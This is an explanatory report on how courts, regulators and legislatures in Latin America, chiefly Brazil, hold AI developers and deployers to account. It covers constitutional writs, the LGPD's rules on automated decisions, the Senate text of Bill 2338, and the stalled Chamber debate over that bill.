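# How Latin American Courts and Legislatures Are Shaping AI Accountability

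## Which institutions in Latin America can hold AI developers and users to account?

AI systems in Latin America now screen loan applications, sort welfare claims, pick faces out of crowds and produce campaign videos. People harmed by these systems usually turn to existing institutions, such as courts, prosecutors, consumer offices and data protection agencies. Few countries in the region have a general AI law. Peru passed one in 2023 and El Salvador in 2025. Brazil's general AI bill, Bill 2338, cleared the Senate in December 2024 and has been before the Chamber of Deputies since. In the meantime, courts and regulators have relied mostly on constitutions, consumer law and data protection law.

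AI accountability means the duty of those who build or use AI to explain what it does, accept scrutiny by an outside body and bear consequences for harm. The developer builds a system and the deployer puts it to use, so a bank that runs a credit model bought from a software firm is a deployer, and so is a ministry that does the same with welfare claims. Four questions make the idea precise enough to compare one country with another:

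1. Who must answer? It may be the developer, the deployer, or a platform that spreads what the system produces.
2. To whom? A judge, a regulator and the injured person are very different audiences.
3. For what? Some rules punish a missed step, such as failing to get consent. Others attach to the harm itself.
4. With what consequence? This runs from publicity, through fines and damages, to an order to switch the system off.

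A law that names the deployer and lists its duties can still achieve little if it gives nobody the power to sanction the deployer.

### Fast actions for one person

Most constitutions in the region give people a quick way to ask a judge to protect their rights, usually called *amparo* ("protection"), which began in nineteenth-century Mexico. The claimant argues that a public authority, or in some countries a private company, is violating a basic right, and asks for an order to stop it. If a Mexican public health service removed a patient from a treatment list because of a computer score, the patient could ask a federal judge to restore the treatment while the case is decided. The ruling normally protects only the person who filed, so other patients removed in the same way would have to file their own claims.

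Colombia's version is the *tutela*, which dates from the Constitution of 1991. Anyone can file one without a lawyer, and the judge has ten days to decide. A Colombian who loses a subsidy because of a scoring program could use a tutela to make the agency explain the score. People can file one against a private company only in certain situations, such as when the company provides a public service or the claimant is defenceless against it. Every tutela ruling goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a small share for review. Its decision in a case about one person's subsidy can set doctrine for the whole state.

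*Habeas data* is narrower. It lets people see and, if necessary, correct what a database holds about them. A Brazilian whom a benefits register wrongly lists as dead could use it to get the entry fixed. It covers government records and other databases of a public character, including those of credit bureaus. Brazil's Constitution sends habeas data cases against acts of the President straight to the Supreme Court, according to the English text in UN Women's *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil 1988, as amended to 2023* (1988). But the drafters had the secret files of the military dictatorship in mind, and files are easier to correct than models. Unlike a wrong date of birth in a file, a model's estimate that someone is a bad credit risk may exist only when the bank requests it.

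Brazil has no amparo under that name. Its writ of mandamus (*mandado de segurança*) does much of the same work against public authorities.

### Who can start a case in Brazil

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, gives people rights against the "controller", the person or company that decides how to use their data. Under the law's consolidated text (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018), people complain to the controller first and, if that fails, may petition the ANPD, the data protection agency, or go to the consumer protection bodies. They may also sue. Small claims courts hear modest disputes, and claimants in the smallest ones don't need a lawyer.

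Several of the LGPD's rules on damages help a claimant who faces an opaque system. The judge may reverse the burden of proof when the claim is plausible and the person lacks the means to prove it or could do so only with excessive difficulty. The company then has to show that it did not process the data, that it broke no rule, or that the fault lay entirely with the victim or a third party. Controllers directly involved in the same harmful processing are jointly liable, and so is an operator (a firm that processes data on a controller's behalf) if it broke the law or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The statute does not mention developers or deployers, but a developer can be a controller when it trains a model on personal data, and a deployer can be one when it feeds a customer's data into a model.

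None of this helps much when each loss is tiny. If a lender's faulty model overcharges a million customers by R$20 each, hardly anyone will go to court, and the lender keeps R$20 million.

The public civil action, a collective lawsuit under a 1985 statute, exists for cases like that. Prosecutors could use it, for example, to stop an app from collecting children's faces without a parent's consent. The compiled text, Presidência da República's *Lei No 7.347, de 24 de julho de 1985* (1985), gives the right to sue to prosecutors, public defenders (state lawyers for people who cannot afford one), all levels of government, and public agencies and companies. Associations may also sue if they are at least a year old and their stated purposes cover the interest at stake, though a judge can waive the one-year requirement. The ANPD is legally an *autarquia*, a type of public agency that the statute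 lists, so on the face of the text it could bring such a suit. Private individuals cannot, but anyone may take evidence to the prosecutors, and public servants must.

Brazilian prosecutors have investigative powers that suit AI cases unusually well, because the company holds the model's error rates and training records, and an ordinary plaintiff would have trouble even knowing what to ask for. Prosecutors can open a civil inquiry and demand documents or expert reports from any public or private body, giving it at least ten working days to respond. Refusing, delaying or omitting technical data they need for the suit is a crime punishable by one to three years in prison. Prosecutors and other public bodies with the right to sue can also settle with the company before trial, in a written agreement that a court will enforce like a judgment.

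The cost rules also favour the plaintiff. Nobody pays court or expert fees in advance, and an association that loses owes the other side nothing unless it acted in bad faith. Judges can award money or order the defendant to change its conduct, and can enforce such orders with daily fines.

A fine attached to an interim order accrues from the first day of disobedience, but the plaintiff can collect it only after a final judgment in its favour, which may take years. Money for collective harm goes into a public fund to repair the damaged interest, not to the overcharged customers. To recover their own R$20, they depend on a related procedure in the consumer code, under which a court first establishes the company's liability to everyone and each victim then claims a share.

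### How one ruling becomes a rule for every court

A 1997 amendment also weakened the public civil action by confining each judgment's effect to the territory of the court that issued it, which makes little sense for an app used nationwide. TJSP's *Repercussão Geral* (2025), a list from the São Paulo state court, records the constitutional challenge to that limit as "Theme 1075". The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 2021, and its ruling bound every court in Brazil.

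The themes are part of a mechanism called *repercussão geral*, or general repercussion. When a party that lost in a lower court appeals on a constitutional question, the Supreme Court decides whether the question matters beyond the two parties. If it does, the Court gives it a theme number and can suspend every pending case in the country that raises the same question, as it did in an older theme on enforcing orders against the state (listed by TJSC, the Santa Catarina state court). When the Court rules, it also adopts a "thesis", a short statement of the rule for other judges to apply. It has created more than 1,300 themes since 2007.

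Brazil's Supreme Court Themes 533 and 987 arose from appeals by Facebook and Google over user posts. The court's rulings set the national rule on when a platform is liable for user content. WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database on the liability of internet companies, sets out the rule in full.

Pereira (2025) concludes that these rulings bind the whole justice system but that no statute extends them to the public administration. Rulings in direct actions, in which bodies such as political parties or the Attorney General challenge a law in the abstract, bind both. So a ministry whose algorithm conflicts with a thesis could keep using it until somebody sues, though that person should win.

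### A constitutional right to data protection

Most AI that affects individuals uses personal data, so data protection law regulates much of what an AI law would otherwise have to. Several constitutions in the region protect such data directly, including Colombia's since 1991, Mexico's since 2009 and Chile's since 2018. In Brazil, the Supreme Court helped establish the right to data protection during the pandemic.

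In April 2020, interviewers for IBGE, Brazil's statistics agency, could no longer visit homes for its household survey. The government ordered phone companies to give IBGE their customers' names, numbers and addresses. It did so through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law but lapses unless Congress adopts it. *A construção jurisprudencial de um direito fundamental de proteção de dados* (Ody and Cunha, 2021) puts the number of consumers affected at more than 230 million, but that exceeds Brazil's population, so the figure presumably counts phone lines. The Court suspended the measure in May. According to the CNJ (2025), the council that oversees Brazil's judiciary, the Court's grounds were intimacy, private life, the free development of personality and the secrecy of data.

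Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, took the decision as the Court's recognition of a fundamental right to data protection. Ody and Cunha looked at the individual opinions and found less agreement. The justices voted ten to one for suspension, but only two recognised data protection as a separate right; the others reached the result through other rights. The decision was also interim, and the lawsuits ended without a final judgment after Congress let the measure lapse.

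The ruling's reasoning may matter more than the vote count. It drew on a 1983 judgment about a national census, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that no personal data is insignificant once computers process it automatically, because its meaning depends on what it can be combined with. A phone number reveals little by itself, but when joined to other records it helps build a profile that the phone's owner has never seen. Machine learning combines data in this way on a vast scale.

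Congress removed the doubt about the right's status in February 2022 by passing Constitutional Amendment 115, which added data protection to the list of fundamental rights and gave the federal government sole power to legislate on it (reproduced in ALEPA, *Emenda Constitucional nº 115, de 10 de fevereiro de 2022*, 2022). That September, the Court named an autonomous right to data protection in a ruling that allowed federal agencies to share data under conditions. Because data protection is now a fundamental right, Congress cannot override it with a later statute. The LGPD alone did not offer this protection because it is an ordinary statute that a later one can override, as Ody and Cunha point out.

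The LGPD is mixed on the fourth question, consequences. The ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction, so the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue once a company earns more than R$2.5 billion there. The power to suspend or prohibit data processing should be a stronger deterrent for a large AI developer, but the ANPD can use it as a final sanction only after imposing a lighter one in the same case.

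### Article 20 and the missing human

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of any decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and affects their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. When asked, the company must give clear information about its criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. If it refuses on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination, giving an outside body access that the customer lacks.

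The 2018 text of Brazil's data protection law promised review by a natural person. A provisional measure deleted that phrase in December 2018. Congress restored the requirement in a separate paragraph when it converted the measure into law, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the first reason given for the veto was harm to the business models of several companies, notably startups. The Portuguese version, Mayer Brown's *Alterações na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2019), adds the reason that consumer credit would become scarcer and more expensive, affecting inflation and monetary policy. It also lists the Central Bank among those that asked for the veto.

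The veto message's argument about inflation seems a stretch. Its argument about credit is more serious, because lenders score applicants in bulk and human review of every refusal would cost money. But the vetoed paragraph required a human only when somebody asked for a review, and the message included no estimate of how many people would. An override needed the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators, and Congress let the veto stand on 2 October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), published that day by the federal IT company Serpro, explained that a machine may now review another machine's decision.

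The word "solely" in Article 20 leaves a second gap, because it is unclear whether a decision still counts as solely automated when an employee clicks "approve" under every score. The ANPD has since addressed Article 20 in a technical note that draws on 124 contributions from companies, civil society, academics and public institutions. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, reports that many contributors wanted any human review to be meaningful, by someone able to understand the decision and reverse it. A technical note can influence how people read the article, but it cannot restore the paragraph that the President vetoed.

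### Why courts and regulators moved first

Part of the explanation is procedural. A legislature can leave a bill in committee for years, but a Brazilian judge cannot refuse to decide a case on the ground that no law covers it, and the Constitution forbids statutes that prevent courts from hearing claims of injury. When someone sues over a deepfake or a credit score, the judge must therefore rule, and can base the ruling on broad rights to dignity, privacy and data protection. The ANPD likewise needed no AI law to act against a company that misuses personal data.

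The Supreme Court has also grown used to writing temporary rules. In 2019, according to CNJ, the Court found that Congress had failed to criminalise homophobia and ruled that the racism statute would apply until Congress passed a specific law. Its June 2025 platform ruling likewise set detailed standards that apply until Congress legislates. In 2023 the Court upheld the Superior Electoral Court's power to make rules against election disinformation, over the objection that electoral judges were taking over the legislature's job.

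That objection has some force, and saying that Congress was silent does not fully answer it. Congress had legislated on platforms in the 2014 internet law, whose liability shield the Court found partly unconstitutional. It also made a choice about human review of automated decisions when it let the veto stand. In some cases where courts seem to be filling a gap in the law, they are disagreeing with a choice that elected politicians made. Whether one welcomes this depends a good deal on how well one thinks those politicians protected the people affected.

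Courts also have to wait for a case, so no judge can make a developer test a credit model before a bank starts using it unless somebody sues. The ANPD comes closer to requiring such tests because it can make a company produce an impact report on its data processing, but only when that processing involves personal data.

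## What would Brazil's AI bill require?

Bill 2338 would require companies to study how certain AI systems affect people's rights, whether or not the systems use personal data, and would let regulators punish companies that don't. The heaviest duties would apply only to uses that the bill treats as high-risk, so the bill's effect depends largely on which uses are on that list and who can change it.

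The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with four senators against. The plenary adopted the text of the Senate's AI committee and reworded one article, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote that text as rapporteur, the member who drafts the version that colleagues vote on. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* contains the draft of 3 December and the reasons for accepting or refusing each amendment. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the committee's vote on 5 December, records the committee's last changes. The Chamber of Deputies may still rewrite the whole bill. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on a report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta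 semana* (2026).

### Who and what the bill covers

The bill defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 1 exempts private, non-commercial use by individuals, services that only store or transport data, systems that exist exclusively for national defence, and research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply to this pre-market work, and anyone who tests a system in real conditions must follow the bill.

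Developers, deployers and distributors (firms that pass a system on for others to use) would all have duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose would count as a developer. For example, a shop that bought a customer-service chatbot and used it to screen job applicants would take on a developer's duties. Several senators wanted a change of purpose alone not to count. Gomes refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. That seems right, since the chatbot's maker would not have tested it on job applicants.

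### Banned uses

Article 13 bans the development, implementation and use of AI for these ends:

- inducing people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end;
- estimating from someone's traits or past behaviour the risk that they will commit an offence;
- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material;
- universal scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide who gets goods, services or benefits, if it is illegitimate or disproportionate;
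- autonomous weapons;
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in places open to the public, with four exceptions.

Developers must also take steps to stop others from using their systems in these ways. The maker of an image generator, for example, would presumably need filters against child abuse material.

The first two bans are weaker than they look because they depend on the system's purpose. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, think the bill would forbid chatbots that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and cite a 14-year-old in the US who died after using one compulsively. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the original bill. But a company that built such a chatbot for entertainment would reply that harm was not its purpose. Although the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities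 covers a harmful "effect" as well as a harmful objective, it follows an opening phrase about purpose, and judges would have to decide which wording prevails.

On a plain reading, the defence exemption in Article 1 cancels the weapons ban for any drone built solely for the armed forces, so the ban would cover only police forces, private security firms and dual-use products. The bill is also unclear about crime prediction. Article 13 bans it, but Article 14 lists profiling by administrative authorities to predict offences as merely high-risk.

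Live facial recognition has the most generous exceptions. Police could use it to investigate a crime if a judge has authorised it in advance and no other means of proof will do. They could also use it to find victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. The warrant exception may make the restriction largely ineffective, because a camera network looking for wanted people has to scan everybody who walks past. The original bill had no warrant exception and also required a specific federal law, according to the English copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023)). The Senate's version does require an official to review each match the algorithm makes.

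### The high-risk list and the missing feeds

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses. Some affect access to opportunities and services: school and university admissions, hiring and dismissal, essential public and private services, and the order in which emergency services answer calls. Others involve the state's power over individuals: tools that help judges establish facts, police analysis of large crime databases, border control, and profiling by administrative investigators. The rest are safety devices in critical infrastructure, autonomous vehicles, medical applications, and systems that infer emotions from physical signs.

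Many entries on the bill's high-risk list apply only under certain conditions. A system for selecting students is high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision, and a diagnostic tool only if it poses a relevant risk to the patient. A system that does not influence the outcome, or that performs a narrow processing task, is not high-risk.

An earlier draft also had an entry for the AI systems of internet applications, which would have covered the algorithms that select what people see on social networks. Gomes deleted it on 3 December 2024, calling it too generic and a possible danger to free expression. Regulators could still have added feeds under Article 15, which lets them add new uses to the list. One of its criteria was risk to the integrity of information, the democratic process and political pluralism. Gomes defended that criterion the same day, citing discussions at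 the UN, UNESCO and the G20, but it had been removed by 5 December. The committee also accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério that reserves for a specific law any rules on the circulation of online content that could affect free expression, including rules on AI that moderates or recommends posts.

Regulators could still list a system because it harms children's development, but Rogério's amendment makes it doubtful that they could list a video feed for that reason.

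Under the Senate's text, no platform would have to produce an impact assessment for its social media feed, although feeds are probably the AI that most Brazilians use most often. There is a decent argument for leaving feeds to a separate law. Rules about which posts people see are rules about speech, and regulators who can expand the list of high-risk systems on their own authority are an odd choice to write them.

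### Who decides that a system is high-risk

The original bill required a preliminary risk assessment of every system before release, and the provider had to keep a record if it concluded that the risk was not high. The Senate made this step voluntary. Article 12 treats it as good practice that may count in a company's favour when a regulator sets a penalty. A company that decides its hiring software is not high-risk therefore does not have to record why. The authority may reclassify the software after hearing the company, and may order an impact assessment, but it must first learn that the software exists.

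Within the twelve categories, each sector's regulators list which uses are high-risk and which are not. A company that disagrees can petition its regulator and attach its own preliminary assessment. To add new uses, regulators must consult the public, analyse the impact of the new rule, hear the affected industries and provide a transition period. Gomes wanted the list to stay open to additions so that a firm with a dangerous but unlisted product would not gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

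### Duties of developers, deployers and public bodies

Article 18 sets duties for the firms that build high-risk systems (developers) and the firms that use them (deployers). Developers must record how they governed the system's development, test its safety, give deployers the information they need, and log the system's operation so that others can check its accuracy. Deployers must document the system's life cycle, test its reliability, check for discriminatory results, and record how far humans supervised it. Both must act against bias that arises from the system's use. These duties are subject to "reasonable efforts" and the state of the art, and trade secrets limit what the firms must share with each other.

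The bill's central document is the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights and of the steps taken to prevent, reduce or reverse the harmful ones. Article 25 requires one whenever a developer or deployer puts a high-risk system on the market. It must cover at least the risks and benefits to rights, the measures against the risks, and evidence of how well those measures work. Companies can otherwise choose their own method, as Zanatta and Rielli note, so regulators may receive studies that they can't easily compare. Developers must share their assessments with the sector regulator, under rules still to be written.

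Public bodies have extra obligations. They must log who used a high-risk system, in which case and for what purpose, and publish their preliminary assessments. If an impact assessment reveals risks that the body can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce, it must stop using the system. The same rules apply to private companies that run public services. The bill does not as plainly require other private companies to stop using a system when an assessment reveals such risks.

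Companies must also report serious incidents to the authority, including grave violations of fundamental rights, the integrity of information, free expression and the democratic process. The committee kept that wording although it had just deleted very similar words from the criteria for high risk, reasoning that reporting a grave incident is different from classifying a system as high risk. As a result, a developer might have to report that its deepfake tool had helped disrupt an election, but regulators could not have put the tool on the high-risk list beforehand because of that danger.

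### General-purpose and generative models

The bill defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model that is trained on large-scale data and can do many different tasks, including ones its developers did not plan for. The models behind the big chatbots fit this description. Their developers must assess the risks of the system. If it poses "systemic risk", they must also document their tests and the remaining risks, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand. They must also cooperate with firms that build services on their models, to the extent of their own role in the supply chain.

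The bill defines systemic risk as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition has no threshold of computing power or number of users, which leaves regulators room to adapt but developers with little certainty about whether they are covered. It is based on rights and does not single out the dangers that occupy much AI safety research, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or evades its operators' control. Those dangers would count through their effects on life and safety.

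Industry-minded senators proposed limiting the duties on these models to high-risk uses. Gomes rejected that because the draft already limited the duties to models with systemic risk. But the committee removed an article on identifying the foreseeable risks of generative AI to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information.

Systems that generate synthetic content must embed an identifier, whatever their level of risk, so that people can check where an image or recording came from and whether someone has altered it. Artists can put the identifier in the credits or the metadata, as long as the work does not risk spreading false information.

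### What affected people could demand

The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, the right to privacy, and the right to freedom from unlawful discrimination, including the correction of biased results. People affected by a high-risk system would also have the right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it, and the right to have a human review it.

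These rights were broader in 2023. The original bill gave everyone affected by AI the right to an explanation within fifteen days, extendable once. The explanation had to include the data used and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in that person's case. The Senate's text requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information within a reasonable time, subject to trade secrets, and lets the regulator set the deadline. The right to human review depends on context, risk and the state of the art. A company may also forgo human supervision of a system if it shows that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then find an effective alternative.

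Senators rejected two amendments that would have guaranteed human review of automated dismissals. But the bill's list of high-risk uses already includes dismissal, so a worker fired on a model's recommendation could still ask for human review.

People could enforce all these rights before a regulator or in court, alone or collectively, which opens the way to public civil actions.

### Liability, fines and supervisors

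*Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen in Marcasur, lists "different civil liability regimes" among the bill's main points. These are mostly Brazil's current regimes. Harm to consumers stays under the consumer code, which generally makes suppliers pay for defective products and services without proof of fault. Other harm stays under the civil code and special statutes, and the judge considers the system's autonomy and degree of risk when choosing the regime. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the system's workings would make proof too onerous.

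The 2023 version would have made developers and deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable to everyone. Consumers lose little from the change. But a job applicant is not the employer's consumer and might have to argue about fault, though the reversed burden of proof makes that argument much easier to win.

Fines would go up to R$50 million or 2% of turnover, the same limits as in the LGPD, and would be just as weak against very large companies. Regulators could also issue warnings, publicise the violation and suspend a system.

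A network of agencies, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA in Portuguese), would supervise AI, with the ANPD as coordinator. Zanatta and Rielli write that in mid-2024 the Senate dropped the idea of a single central authority and chose to use existing regulators, such as the Central Bank and the health agency Anvisa. No agency in the network would outrank another. The ANPD would have full power to make rules and impose penalties only for economic activities that have no regulator of their own, a role Brasil de Fato describes as residual.

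This design makes use of Anvisa's knowledge of medical devices, which the ANPD lacks, but people's protection would depend on how much each regulator prioritizes it. Recruitment software has no obvious regulator, so the ANPD would presumably oversee it.

### How the copyright rules work

Articles 62 to 66 cover the books, songs, articles and images that developers use to train models. Article 62 requires developers to disclose the protected content they used. Article 63 lets research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works without permission. According to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, the mining must have a non-commercial purpose, must not aim mainly to reproduce or distribute the work, must go no further than its purpose requires, and must not unjustifiably harm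 the owner's economic interests.

Outside that exception, rights holders may forbid the use of their works, and developers of commercially available systems must pay them for training on those works. Payment doesn't depend on having objected, so "opt-out", as the right to forbid use is often called, is slightly misleading. In an ordinary opt-out, anyone may use a work for free unless its owner objects. Under the Senate's text, a newspaper that never objected could still claim payment from a company that trained a commercial chatbot on its archive, while a public library that mined the same archive for non-commercial research would owe nothing.

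According to a submission to the Câmara dos Deputados, the bill bases payment on what goes into a model, through licences, not on its output. The bill sets no tariff, so the parties would negotiate the price. Article 66 also requires AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect that person's personality rights.

Some critics find the exception too broad and others too narrow. One presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados argues that Article 63 breaches the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which lets countries allow free use only in certain special cases, because the article allows generalised, large-scale use. That seems overstated for a rule that names its beneficiaries and excludes commercial purposes. Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, told the Câmara that companies produce 90% of innovation and should have the exception too, as long as they do not reproduce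 the works. The institute would let anyone mine a work unless the author had objected in advance in machine-readable form.

The institute's concern about cost deserves an answer, because a developer that trains on billions of web pages cannot bargain with each author. The scheme would need collecting societies or something like them, and most people who write on the web do not belong to one.

The Chamber may delete the bill's entire copyright section, a possibility that a copyright committee of Brazil's bar institute examined in July 2026 in IAB Nacional's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). The Culture Ministry had already argued, in slides for the Câmara dos Deputados, that a bill without these articles would burden companies and users. The argument has some logic, because the 1998 copyright law has no exception for text and data mining. Deleting the section would also remove the permission that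 libraries and universities stand to gain.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a R$20,000 loan through her bank's app, and a model the bank bought from a software firm rejects her application within seconds.

The hardest question in the case is whether the model is high-risk. The 2023 bill's high-risk list included systems that assess people's ability to take on debt or set their credit rating, but the Senate's list doesn't mention credit. Her lawyer could argue that a loan is an "essential" private service, which the Senate's list does cover. The bank's lawyer would reply that the 2023 bill listed credit ratings and essential services separately, so its drafters did not think one included the other, and that the Senate kept only essential services. The bank's argument is stronger on the current text, but the Central Bank, which asked for the 2019 veto of human review, could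 still put lending on its list for the financial sector or add it as a new use.

If the Central Bank did list consumer lending, the bank would need an impact assessment. It would have to keep records of accuracy tests, checks for discriminatory results (such as whether the model refuses people from certain neighbourhoods more often than their repayment records justify), and how far employees supervised the model. The software firm would have to supply the information behind these documents. The app would have to tell the customer that an AI was involved and how to exercise her rights.

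She could then ask for a free explanation in plain language, contest the refusal and have a human review it, but she would have no right to the loan itself. If the bank ignored her, she could complain to the regulator or sue. Prosecutors could bring a public civil action if the bank ignored applicants' requests generally.

A bank with R$100 billion in annual revenue would probably worry more about a suspension of its model than about the fine, because the R$50 million ceiling is 0.05% of its revenue.

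Article 20 of the LGPD would continue to apply alongside the bill, so she would keep what she has today.

| | LGPD Article 20, in force | Senate text, lending not high-risk | Senate text, lending high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | Only the criteria and procedures, on request | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | As under the LGPD | Explanation of her own result, subject to trade secrets |
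| Review | Yes, but a machine may do it | As under the LGPD | By a human, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |
| If an employee clicks "refuse" on the model's advice | She may lose the right, because the decision is no longer "solely" automated | As under the LGPD | She keeps her rights, which also cover recommendations |
| Study of the model's effects on rights | Only if the ANPD asks for a report on data processing | Only if the authority orders one | Required |

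If the Central Bank left lending off its list of high-risk uses, the bill would give a loan applicant a notice and the right to have discriminatory bias corrected, but not an explanation of how the model had scored her. Without that explanation, she would struggle to use the right to correction.

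## Why has Brazil's AI bill not become law?

The two houses of Brazil's Congress have passed different AI bills. The Chamber of Deputies passed its bill in 2021. The Senate set that bill aside and passed Bill 2338 in December 2024. The deputies have argued over the Senate's text since then, but had not voted on it by early December 2026.

### Two houses, two bills

The Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, was a short statement of principles. It left the detail to sector regulators, favoured fault-based liability and contained no fines. Academics and digital rights groups thought it would do little for people harmed by AI, and in early 2022 the Senate asked a committee of eighteen jurists to draft a replacement. Laura Schertel Mendes was the committee's rapporteur. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the jurists' draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

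According to a committee transcript from the Senado Federal, the senators considered Pacheco's Bill 2338 together with seven others, including PL 21/2020, and the rapporteur recommended passing Pacheco's. Under the Constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the house where it began, which decides whether to accept the changes. The deputies would therefore have had the last word if the senators had amended PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber, but the senators passed a Senate bill instead. Even if the Chamber rewrites Bill 2338 entirely, the Senate can reject the changes and send its own version to the president.

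### Hearings, seminars and missed dates

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the Senate passed it. The Chamber gave it to a special committee, and Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a vote. The committee's chair, Luísa Canziani, had already written a much lighter AI bill as the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020.

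*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) counts who spoke at the eleven hearings with outside guests. Companies and business groups made up 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and academia 15%. These shares varied widely between sessions. No civil society group spoke at the session on competitiveness or at the two on infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), but civil society made up 80% of the second session on copyright. The researchers accepted each speaker's label without checking whether any group registered as civil society was speaking for companies.

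Regional seminars followed in October 2025. Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil, but the seminars did not bring the committee closer to a text.

In 2026 the Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, agreed with the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, that Ribeiro would publish his report on 19 May and the plenary would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar.

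Motta was more specific on 9 June, when reporters asked him about a vote that week. He said that the report was unfinished, the agenda was blocked, and he still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Under the constitution, when the Chamber misses its deadline on a bill that the president has marked urgent, it can vote on little else until it has dealt with that bill. This blockage is temporary. The Senate's final say over the bill is a more lasting problem, because deputies have little reason to use political capital on changes that senators will undo.

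By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By late August Ribeiro had still not delivered his report.

### What each side wants

Industry resisted the bill before it left the Senate. Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the opponents in December 2024. But few companies argue for having no law. In a study of the bill, the industry federation of Minas Gerais complained that the lack of a specific framework creates uncertainty (FIEMG, 2025). Companies' best argument is that this bill would not remove that uncertainty. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law promising predictability could produce the opposite. The warning has some merit, because the Senate's text leaves so much to regulators,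 from the meaning of systemic risk to the high-risk lists, that a company could read the whole statute and still not know which duties it had.

Some speakers at the hearings proposed fixes to the bill, including separate rules for general models and the products built on them. Business representatives also wanted a safe harbour, under which regulators would presume that a company complies if it follows international technical standards.

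Copyright produced some of the most heated exchanges. Deputies as far apart as Adriana Ventura of the free-market party Novo and Reginaldo Lopes of the Workers' Party requested a hearing on generative AI and copyright, according to a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados. Artists and publishers want developers to pay for training. Technology companies mostly replied that they cannot license everything in advance. They proposed that copyright owners opt out through robots.txt, a file with a website's instructions for automated crawlers, and that any payment depend on a system's output or go through a collective scheme.

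The creators have the stronger argument about proof. Once a developer has trained a model, hardly anyone can show that a particular song contributed to a particular output, so a payment tied to output would miss most of the people whose work the developer used. A payment tied to training needs only a list of the works used. But the companies are more convincing about practicality, since most web authors have no collecting society.

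Digital rights groups are defending a text that they already regard as a compromise. In the Senate, they lost strict liability, the rules on social media feeds and a fuller right to explanation. They mainly argue that the 1988 Constitution does not let Congress trade fundamental rights for growth, and they point to current discrimination by algorithms. Every reopening of the text so far has weakened it, so a quick vote on a version they dislike may be their best available outcome.

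The government has acted both for and against regulation. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for strong AI governance at the G20 summit on 18 November 2024. Days later, a commentary in Brasil de Fato accused his government of helping to dismantle the Senate bill. The Culture Ministry has fought for the copyright section, while other parts of the government want data centres. The United States has also made Brazil's digital rules a trade grievance.

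The right-wing opposition's position on the bill is not straightforward. Eduardo Gomes, who wrote the Senate's text, belongs to the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Its members have mainly worried about censorship, because a regulator that can punish an AI system for damaging "the integrity of information" could end up judging political speech. The worry is reasonable, but the Senate addressed most of it by removing feeds and the information integrity criterion from the high-risk rules.

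### Would the bill drive investment away?

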